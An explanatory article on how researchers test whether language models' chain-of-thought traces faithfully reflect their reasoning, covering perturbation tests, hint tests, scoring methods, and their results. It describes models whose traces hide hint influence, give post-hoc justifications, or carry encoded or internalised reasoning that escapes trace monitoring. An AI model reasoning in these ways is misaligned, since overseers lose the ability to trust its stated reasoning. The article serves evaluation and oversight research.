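# Measuring chain-of-thought faithfulness with perturbation tests and baseline models

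## What does it mean for a model's stated reasoning to be faithful?

Many large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time, write out working before they answer a question. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or a trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample in which researchers at the AI developer Anthropic gave a model the sum 264 + 964. The model broke 964 into 900 and 64, added the 900 to 264 to get 1164, added the 64 to get 1228, and gave 1228 as its answer. Every step of the trace is correct, and so is the answer, but this doesn't show whether the trace produced the answer.

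A model's answer does not necessarily come from its reasoning trace. Each new piece of text depends on everything before it, so when the model answers, it can draw on both the question and the trace. It might copy 1228 from the last line of its working, or it might compute the sum directly from the question, as large models often can with numbers this small. The text looks the same in both cases. As Lanham and colleagues point out, the trace can come before the answer without causing it.

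Faithfulness matters in practice because people use reasoning traces to oversee models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes how the company has relied on traces so far and predicts that this oversight will get harder as models scale. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning. Without any written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had reached about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

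### How a model comes to write traces

Developers build a model in stages, and the link between trace and answer can change at any of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue a piece of writing but has had little practice as an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls all the later stages post-training.

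Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. If the examples contain worked reasoning, the model learns to write that too.

The next stage, preference training, uses comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same question, and developers train a second model to predict the rankings. The first model then learns to write answers that the second scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the second model and trains the first directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

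The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts maths or coding problems, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the program checks only the final answer, so the trace can be anything that helps the model get the answer right, or at least does not hurt.

The Allen Institute for AI has made the whole sequence public for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The team turned it into a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They also made Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning trace, and RL-Zero, a line that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.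 They released checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so anyone can run the same test before and after a given stage, which few developers allow.

The team included reasoning traces late in the base model's training to prepare it for what came after. A base model may therefore have seen a lot of written-out reasoning before anyone explicitly trains it to reason.

### What faithfulness is, and what it is not

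Most of this research uses a definition from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. The definition is older than the models it now describes and was written for explanations of language software in general, including heat maps that highlight the words a system supposedly relied on. Under this definition, a chain of thought is faithful if its written steps match the process that led to the answer.

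A faithful trace can contain mistakes. Suppose the model had written 1164 + 64 = 1218 and answered 1218. The answer would be wrong, but the trace might still record exactly how the model went wrong, which is what someone looking for the error would want. Flawless working can also be unfaithful, if the model got its answer some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers. An explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and grading it against the right answer brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

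Faithfulness is also different from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of the reasons. If the account is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no account. They also rule out human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to rate the explanation would not need one. Their warning still applies to language models, which learn from human writing and so can be expected to produce traces that read like sensible human reasoning.

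Causal dependence, the extent to which changing the trace changes the answer, is the property closest to faithfulness and the one most often confused with it. The two usually occur together, because a trace with no effect on the answer is unlikely to describe how the model reached it. But either can occur without the other. A model might settle on an answer internally, by the same steps it later writes down, so that the trace is accurate but has no effect on the answer. Or the answer might depend entirely on the trace, but through some feature of the text that no reader would notice.

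Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation short enough to read must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. This question is more useful but harder to answer, because nobody has an independent record of the model's real process to compare with the trace. Lanham and colleagues list this lack as a key limitation of their own work, and it applies to nearly all work since. Researchers therefore have to look for particular ways in which a trace could be unfaithful.

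### Three ways a trace can mislead

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) define three such failures and train a small version of Olmo 3 Think to show each one. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Knowing how each flaw was planted makes it easier to picture.

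In **post-hoc reasoning**, the model settles on its answer before it writes the trace, or very early in it, and the rest of the text only leads up to that answer. To produce this, Liu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write out the full reasoning. They think it arises naturally because training rewards a correct final answer but not reaching it through the text. The trace may contain nothing false, and in the addition example it would look exactly like the working the model wrote.

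In **encoded reasoning**, the answer does depend on the trace, but the information is in a private convention, such as a choice of words or a pattern of punctuation, rather than in the ordinary meaning of the sentences. Liu and colleagues built their example with a fixed codebook that replaced numbers and key terms with other words but left the logic intact. The resulting text is visibly strange. A trace that reads normally but carries information in its spacing or synonyms would be more worrying. Liu and colleagues suggest that training that puts pressure on the trace itself, for instance by penalising certain thoughts, could push a model toward this kind of encoding.

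**Internalised reasoning** is reasoning that a model does in its internal computation and does not show in its text. A model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so even an irrelevant trace gives it extra computation. Liu and colleagues trained their model to write calendar calculations while solving a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros, and then to give the right answer to the puzzle. In February 2026, they noted that researchers had shown this behaviour only in heavily fine-tuned models.

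There is a limit to how much a model can hide like this, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token. A long enough series of steps, each needing the result of the one before, cannot fit inside a single pass, so the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. On a hard enough problem, then, the trace must carry something the model uses, though a human may not be able to read it. The argument doesn't establish how hard the problem must be, and the GPT-6 Astra result suggests that the threshold has moved a long way.

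### Two families of test

Perturbation tests edit the trace. The researcher keeps the question fixed, then cuts, corrupts, rewords or replaces the working, and sees whether the model's answer changes. Lanham and colleagues set the pattern for these in 2023. Different edits expose different failures, and Liu and colleagues worked out in advance what each should do:

| Kind of trace | Remove the trace | Reword it | Swap in an unrelated trace |
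|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Answer suffers | Little effect | Answer suffers |
| Post-hoc | Little effect | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
| Encoded | Answer suffers | Answer suffers | Answer suffers |
| Internalised | Answer suffers | Little effect | Little effect |

Their model organisms broadly followed the pattern, though some signals faded or appeared late in training. Liu and colleagues caution that the edits measure the trace's causal influence, and that a trace without these particular faults is not necessarily perfectly faithful.

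Hint tests change the question rather than the trace. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They then repeat the question with a hint pointing to a different option, chosen at random, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably swayed it. A second language model then checks whether the hint appears in the trace as a reason for the answer. The trace counts as faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't. They exclude cases where the model does not switch.

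In introducing a later study of its own, Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student's written working mentions the note.

The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). The paper tested models on prompts whose worked examples favoured a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards it, but their traces gave other reasons and did not mention the examples. Those models are long out of date, but the result shaped the field. Before then, it was easier to assume that a model's stated reasoning gave the reasons for its answer.

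The hint test is attractive because the researcher knows one fact about the model's process, that the hint changed the answer. Perturbation tests don't provide such a fact, but Zaman and Srivastava argue that people have read too much into it. When they ran the hint test on three small models, it marked at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful in every setting. In their view, a trace compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so a missing hint may show only that the trace is incomplete.

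To check, they sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and sixteen samples, the figure was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When they hid the hint in formatting or metadata, extra samples made almost no difference. Incompleteness therefore explains some of the omissions, but very few of them for some kinds of hint. Even when more samples would reveal the hint, someone with only one trace to read may not see it mentioned.

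Zaman and Srivastava then ran a perturbation test on traces that had failed the hint test, replacing each whole trace with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. The two results are compatible because a hint can influence the reasoning, and the reasoning can influence the answer, even if the trace never mentions the hint.

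## How do early answering and the other perturbation tests work?

Lanham and colleagues published four perturbation tests in July 2023. Replacing a trace with three dots is a simplified version of one of them. The other three cut the trace short, put a mistake into it, or reword it. The researchers did not treat a good result on any one test as proof of faithfulness. Most later work reuses the four tests, often under the same names but with different procedures.

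### Collecting the traces

Lanham and colleagues worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They chose eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which they expected written reasoning to help. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, AQuA contains algebra word problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from China's civil service exam. MMLU draws on exams in 57 subjects. TruthfulQA contains factual questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and HellaSwag contains passages for which the model must choose the best ending.

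The researchers gave the model each question with its answer options and the words "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote its reasoning from there. They collected 100 reasoning traces per question, making the model's word choice partly random so that the traces differed. They then used a second prompt to ask for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave each option. Because the reasoning is separate from the answer, the researchers can run the tests by changing the reasoning and then asking the same final question.

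Standard software split each trace into sentences, and each sentence counted as one step. The traces were short by current standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had three to six.

In one AQuA question, 30% of an invented people called the Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those TV owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model's trace has four sentences. The first two restate the figures, the third multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and the fourth gives the correct answer, option D.

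### Early answering

In early answering, researchers cut the trace after each sentence and ask the model to answer immediately. The Huhulian trace gives five versions of the prompt, ranging from one with no reasoning, to one with only the first sentence, and so on up to the full trace. If the model picks D after seeing only the restated figures, it did not need the written multiplication to get there. If it picks D only once the third sentence is included, the multiplication probably mattered.

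This test looks for post-hoc reasoning. Lanham and colleagues reason that if further sentences no longer change the answer, the model had reached its conclusion before it wrote them.

The match rate is the share of cases in which the answer after the cut equals the answer after the full trace. It doesn't depend on whether either answer is correct, so a switch from one wrong option to another counts as a changed answer.

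Researchers can plot the match rate against the proportion of the trace kept. The curve always ends at 1, because at that point the full-trace answer is compared with itself. The area over the curve (AOC) is the space between the curve and the top of the graph. A higher AOC means the answer depends more on the trace.

Suppose that a set of four-sentence traces gives these match rates:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
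|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Lanham and colleagues describe the AOC in words and don't give a formula for the area. The calculation here uses the trapezoid rule, a common choice that joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Each of the four strips under the curve is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the match rates at its two edges:

Area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70

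AOC = 1 − 0.70 = 0.30

A study could reasonably use a different rule, such as leaving out the last point, where a match is guaranteed, and averaging the remaining four. The same answers would then give an average of 0.625 and an AOC of 0.375. AOC values from two studies are comparable only if both calculated the area in the same way.

The AOC also doesn't show where in the trace the answer changes. In the example, the model gradually settles on its final answer. The AOC would still be 0.30 if the match rate stayed at about 0.66 until the last sentence and then jumped to 1, so the curve is worth looking at as well.

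Because traces differ in length, Lanham and colleagues calculated an AOC for each length and averaged them, weighting each by its share of the traces. If 60% of the traces had four sentences and an AOC of 0.30, and 40% had five sentences and an AOC of 0.20, the task would score 0.26.

### Adding mistakes

The second test also looks for post-hoc reasoning, but it gives the model wrong information, whereas early answering only withholds information. A separate model that has only been pretrained receives the question and one sentence of the trace, and rewrites the sentence with at least one error. Its instructions include example errors, such as a wrong lap count for a runner and a claim that voluntary legal work is a legal duty. The original model then gets its own trace up to that sentence, followed by the faulty version. It writes new reasoning from there and answers.

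In the Huhulian problem, the error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%. None of the options was 6%, so it chose C, which is 4.67%. The model had clearly used the faulty figure, and the test counts the move from D to C as a changed answer.

Lanham and colleagues describe the model as choosing the option closest to its result, which they say it often does, but 6% is slightly closer to 7.2% than to 4.67%. If the model had chosen the closest option, it would have gone back to D, and the test would have recorded no change even though the model had followed the mistake all the way through.

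The researchers found that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have been poor. They plotted the match rate against the mistake's position in the trace and calculated an AOC as before.

### What the first two tests found

These results describe one model from 2023. They are still the figures that later studies most often start from:

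| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
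| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |

The same model depended on its reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences of the trace. On the three sets of science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. A single faithfulness score for a model therefore leaves out large differences between tasks.

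The two tests put the tasks in almost the same order, which is some evidence that they measure the same thing. But adding mistakes gives a higher AOC on every task. One likely reason is that a mistake pushes the model toward a different answer, while cutting the trace short only removes support for the original one. Another likely reason is chance, because the model rewrites the rest of its trace after the mistake, and two traces for the same question sometimes reach different answers even without a perturbation. The AOC for adding mistakes does not correct for this.

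Lanham and colleagues found little relation between the AOC and the accuracy gained from reasoning. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet the AOC is higher than on four tasks where reasoning helped. We would expect this if a trace can change many answers but makes about as many wrong as it corrects.

The claim needs a qualification because the correlation between early-answering AOC and accuracy gain depends on one task. It is about 0.7 across all eight tasks but about −0.1 without AQuA, which ranks first on both measures. Eight tasks are too few to settle whether the two measures are related, but they are enough to show that accuracy gain is a poor substitute for running the early-answering test.

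The answer a model gives without any reasoning is a much better substitute. How often it matched the answer given after the full trace (the match rate at 0% of the trace) predicted the order of the tasks well, so the researchers used only this measure to compare models of different sizes, which saved a great deal of computation.

### Filler tokens

The third test checks for internalised reasoning. A trace might help because each token adds computation, not because of what the words say.

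To check whether extra computation could explain the benefit of reasoning, Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with strings of "..." tokens, varying the length from zero to that of the longest trace for that question in steps of five tokens. They measured accuracy, whereas the first two tests measure the match rate. If the blank tokens had improved accuracy, that explanation would have remained plausible.

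The strings of dots did not improve accuracy on any task. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly as the strings got longer, perhaps because long runs of dots were unlike the model's training text.

Filler can help newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models maths problems and made them answer immediately, with or without filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. The kind of filler made little difference, with dots giving 50% and mock-Latin placeholder text giving 51%.

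Greenblatt's prompts included ten solved examples, so the set-up differed from the one used in 2023. But the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from filler on arithmetic problems in Greenblatt's set-up. This suggests that the new result is mainly due to changes in the models rather than the prompts.

Several openly available models can use filler too. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two of them on systems of equations. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The researchers could also read intermediate values of the calculation from the models' internal states while the models processed the dots. Copying those states from one problem into another often changed the model's answer, so the models were using the dots to calculate.

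Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points, depending on the model, the task and the choice of filler. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, however, a filler of 100 counting numbers lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%. The 2023 result therefore cannot substitute for a filler test on a current model.

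### Paraphrasing

The fourth test checks for encoded reasoning, a private code in the wording of the trace. A language model rewords the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, with instructions to keep exactly the same information. This model isn't shown the question, which limits its ability to improve the argument. The original model then continues from the reworded opening to the end of the trace and answers.

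Lanham and colleagues avoided rewording whole traces because the closing sentences nearly always state the answer. A reworded "the answer is D" still leads to D, whether or not the trace contained a code.

If hidden information in the wording had made the model more accurate, rewording should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy barely changed on almost all of the tasks. The researchers also checked how often the final answer matched the original one. If a code had been spread across the whole trace, rewording only the opening would have garbled it, and the match rate would have stayed flat or fallen as they reworded more. On most tasks the match rate rose smoothly, presumably because a longer opening gives the model more of the original argument, even in new words. The rate was flatter at first for six-sentence traces on AQuA and LogiQA, but even there, the accuracy results make it unlikely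 that a code was helping the model.

Paraphrase scores must be read in the opposite direction from the others. A high match rate after a cut, a mistake or a blanked-out trace is a bad sign, because the model reached the same answer without the reasoning it had written. It is a good sign after a paraphrase, because the meaning of the text was enough to produce the answer. Averaging the four raw match rates would therefore give a number with no clear meaning, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reverses the paraphrase score before comparing it with the others.

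This reading assumes that the paraphrase keeps the meaning, and it may not. In the sample that Lanham and colleagues print, the original trace concludes that the only thing light and sound have in common is that both are waves, and it picks option C. The reworded version mentions that both are waves but ends by stressing their differences, and it doesn't pick an option. Someone given only the reworded version might well answer differently, even if the original wording contained no hidden code.

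Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They told their rewording model to preserve the exact meaning, but it changed the text a great deal, and the answer changed in 16% of cases. Swapping a single word for its opposite changed the answer in only 8%. They concluded that their paraphrases in effect damaged the reasoning, so they counted a changed answer as evidence that the model relied on it. In the 2023 study, the same change would have counted against faithfulness.

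An answer that stays the same after paraphrasing can also mislead, because the paraphrase may have preserved a hidden code, especially one that survives ordinary rewording, such as a code in the order of the points. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that paraphrasing by a language model cannot reliably remove every kind of encoding. The paper examines a related method, in which researchers train one copy of a model on original traces and another on paraphrased ones, then compare their performance. If the two copies do equally well, the original traces may have contained no code, or the paraphraser may have left the code in place.

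### What later versions change

Some later studies score each question separately. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a method for making models rely more on their reasoning, cuts each trace after every sentence and records 1 if the answer matches the final one and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer settles after the second sentence of a four-sentence trace, the scores are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. By the trapezoid rule, the area is 0.625, so the AOC for that question is 0.375. The task score is the average over all questions.

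Averaging the separate AOCs gives the same overall score as averaging the curves first, if both studies calculate the area in the same way. Giving each question its own AOC also lets researchers see how much the scores vary and compare two models question by question.

*CASE* also provides recent figures for three of the tasks from 2023. These come from 500 questions per task, before the models had any of the training that the paper proposes:

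| Early-answering AOC | 2023 assistant (175B) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The tasks fall in the same order for all four models, even though the newer three are far smaller than the 2023 assistant and the prompts were different. The last model, which learned to write long reasoning, depends on its traces much more than the others do. This did not make its reasoning good, as its accuracy on LogiQA was 26%, about what guessing among four options would give.

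Another change to the original tests is to measure the answer's probability instead of counting how often the answer changes. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 with the full trace and 0.55 after an edit. The answer is still the most likely one, so counting changed answers would miss the large drop in probability.

Resck and colleagues use two measures that would detect this. The first is the plain drop, z − z′, where z is the probability of the original answer with the intact trace and z′ is its probability after the edit. The second is the drop in the logarithm, log z − log z′. Here the plain drop is 0.44 and the logarithmic drop is about 0.59. They prefer the logarithm because the plain drop can never be larger than the starting probability, which disadvantages a model that was unsure to begin with. A tenfold fall gives the same logarithmic drop whatever the starting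 probability. In their data, the two measures ranked individual cases almost identically, and both agreed fairly well with the count of changed answers.

There is some direct evidence that probabilities are better. For their *Causal Lens* benchmark, Zaman and Srivastava altered the facts stored in models so that they could tell which explanation was true. For example, one copy of a model was altered to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that fits the copy being tested.

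On these fact-checking questions, with a small Qwen model, early answering favoured the right explanation 3% of the time when it counted changed answers and 75% of the time when it used probabilities. For the filler test, the figures were 1% and 82%. Much of the difference probably comes from ties, which the benchmark counts as failures. Most edits leave the answer unchanged for both explanations, so counting changed answers gives both the same score. Using probabilities breaks the ties, but not always in favour of the right explanation. On the benchmark's other three tasks, early answering with probabilities did about as well as chance.

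Zaman and Srivastava suggest one reason for such poor results. A cut can leave broken or odd text, and the model's confidence may fall because the text is unfamiliar rather than because the missing reasoning mattered. A score sensitive to small changes in confidence will also pick up this drop.

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) guard against this by restricting the errors they use. They put an error into one step and delete everything after it. They keep only errors that change the length by at most two tokens and leave the text about as predictable to the model as before, with a looser limit for some tasks. Then they measure the margin between the correct answer and its closest rival, using the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. They scale the margin so that it can be compared across models,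 and report the percentage by which it falls. For example, a margin that drops from 4 to 2 has fallen by 50%.

This measure can also be negative. On a set of logic puzzles, Google's Gemma 2 model was right 99% of the time, and errors in its reasoning increased the margin by about half on average, meaning that the model became more confident of the correct answer. On the same puzzles, errors reduced the margin of Meta's Llama 3.1 by 84%. Since Ye and colleagues used only cases that the models had answered correctly, a count of changed answers would have shown little for Gemma except that it was ignoring its trace, and not that the trace was reducing its confidence in the correct answer.

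The filler test has changed the most. Many studies now replace the whole trace with a single ellipsis and check whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava do this in their work on hints because filler without repetition had given more reliable measurements in their benchmark. This version measures how much the answer depends on having the trace at all. It cannot show whether a model uses blank tokens, which the original was designed to test, because one ellipsis provides almost no extra computation.

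Other tests have also changed since 2023. When Resck and colleagues run early answering, they cut the trace only once, after the first third, so there is no curve and no AOC. When they add a mistake, they change one word and keep the rest of the trace, whereas in 2023 the model rewrote the rest and could recover. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one of the four tests does not consistently improve its results on the others.

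Even similar tests can disagree. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis should have much the same effect as removing it entirely, which is the first step in early answering. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Easy, *CASE* reports low scores on both tests, with the ellipsis changing 4% of answers and early answering giving an AOC of 0.03. For Qwen3-8B on the same task, the ellipsis changed 54% of answers, but the AOC was only 0.02. This could happen if the traces were long and the first sentence settled nearly every answer. Otherwise, the ellipsis itself must have disrupted the model.

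## What does a changed or unchanged answer show?

Let f(Q, T) be the answer a model gives to question Q with trace T. A perturbation test edits the trace to T′ and checks whether f(Q, T′) differs from f(Q, T). The comparison shows whether that edit changed the answer to that question. It doesn't show whether the words in T describe what the model did, so neither a changed nor an unchanged answer is enough to determine whether the trace is faithful.

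### The strict path from question to trace to answer

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI forums, set out the problem in 2024. Many studies treat faithfulness as if it meant a strict causal path:

question → trace → answer

On this picture, the question affects the answer only through the trace, so f(Q, T) depends only on T. nostalgebraist argues that this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

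It isn't necessary because one internal process could produce both the trace and the answer:

trace ← internal reasoning → answer

A trace may be accurate even if editing it doesn't change the answer. This is most likely on easy questions, which the model can answer with little written reasoning.

A chain of thought isn't necessarily faithful just because the model reaches its answer only through the written trace. The trace might contain encoded reasoning, in which case a reader would come away with the wrong reason for the answer.

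nostalgebraist also doubts that the strict path is desirable. Imagine asking a model which language most people speak in Paris, then inserting a trace that says Paris is in France and everyone in France speaks Italian. The model can answer "Italian", which fits the text but is false, or "French", which is true but contradicts the text. By the strict standard "French" is the unfaithful answer, though most people would prefer a model that gives it.

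Lanham and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2023. They wrote that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. They meant each test to rule out one kind of failure and relied on using several together, but they did not know whether their list of possible failures was complete or how much weight each test deserved. They measured dependence because they thought a trace was more likely to be faithful if the answer depended on it. If a trace has no effect on the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to be accurate, and if it does have an effect, there are fewer ways for it to mislead. This reasoning still holds if nostalgebraist is right about what a result proves.

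### A changed answer can hide the real reason

In their hint experiments, Zaman and Srivastava found that a changed answer does not always mean a faithful trace. They tested whether traces that never mention the hint still carry its influence to the answer, using causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that bypasses it.

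For each question, they had a version with the hint and a version without it, plus the trace the model wrote for each. They then mixed the questions and traces and recorded p, the probability of the hinted option:

Direct effect = p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

Indirect effect = p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

Suppose the hinted option starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint to the question while keeping the original trace raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the original question but using the trace written with the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30.

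With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The traces pushed the models towards the professor's answer even when the question no longer contained the hint. The direct effect was often about as large, which is evidence against the strict path, since a strict path would make it zero. The balance between the two effects also depended on the hint, as metadata that gave away the answer had a mainly direct effect, while black squares marking the answers worked mainly through the trace.

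Zaman and Srivastava present these results as a defence of written reasoning because they show that the traces affected the answers. But the results also show that a changed answer guarantees little. If someone blanked out one of these traces and the answer changed, the trace would pass the perturbation test, but a reader still wouldn't learn from it that the model had followed a professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava would call the trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. That is partly a disagreement about words, but someone checking whether a model defers to authority needs the fact that the trace omits.

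The conflict between the two kinds of test also appears in larger models. Zaman and Srivastava took traces from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. The highest rate of changed answers was 72%, in a setting with the black-squares hint. With the metadata hint, almost no answers changed, except for Qwen on one set of questions.

One weakness is that the language model used to judge whether a trace mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the perturbation test on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

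### An unchanged answer can come from an honest trace

Someone who can multiply 24 by 30 in their head may still work it out on paper and copy the result. They would give the same answer without the paper, which shows that they didn't need it, but not that they didn't use it. Early answering has the same weakness. It shows that a model can answer when someone interrupts it, but the model may not have settled on that answer before the interruption.

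In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for settled answers inside five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used four sets of yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a social action was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

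They recorded each model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, at the last token before the trace began. They then subtracted the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for questions it went on to answer "yes". On new questions, they measured how closely the activations lined up with this difference. They scored the method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case lines up better than a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

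They also ran two perturbation tests on 50 correct answers for each model and task. One replaced the trace with an ellipsis. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5 to change a few words so that the trace implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | AUC before the trace | Answers changed by ellipsis (%) | Answers changed by misleading trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
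| Social judgements | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The ellipsis test and the internal evidence agree on anachronisms and social judgements, where the answer was readable before the trace began and removing the trace rarely changed it. On logical deduction, removing the trace also changed few answers, but the answer was much harder to read beforehand. In some of these cases, the model may have been able to answer straight away but actually worked the answer out as it wrote. The evidence is only suggestive, because the method for reading the answer tests for one simple pattern and could miss an answer stored in a more complicated form.

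The two perturbation tests also give conflicting results, because whether a model's answer changes depends on what replaces the trace. On anachronisms, the ellipsis changed at most 14% of any model's answers, while the misleading trace changed at least 52%. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that the models ignored their traces, and the second that they relied on them. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models form an answer early but that contrary text can still override it.

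Cox and colleagues tested whether the early answer had any influence by pushing the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This changed more answers than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Some of the resulting traces contained invented facts, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, the model gave correct premises and then contradicted them. In one case, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

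The push continued through the final answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer itself rather than on an earlier decision. It had barely more effect than an unrelated push on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The evidence for early commitment comes mainly from small models without such training.

A removal test counts a trace as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it, but the model may still have used the knowledge in the trace. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with a method that applies only to such cases. They trained the model to forget one written step, then asked the question again with no trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces contained a step that, once forgotten, changed the answer. The model apparently relied on the knowledge in that step whether or not it wrote the step down. However, the training may also damage related knowledge,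 despite a constraint meant to limit this.

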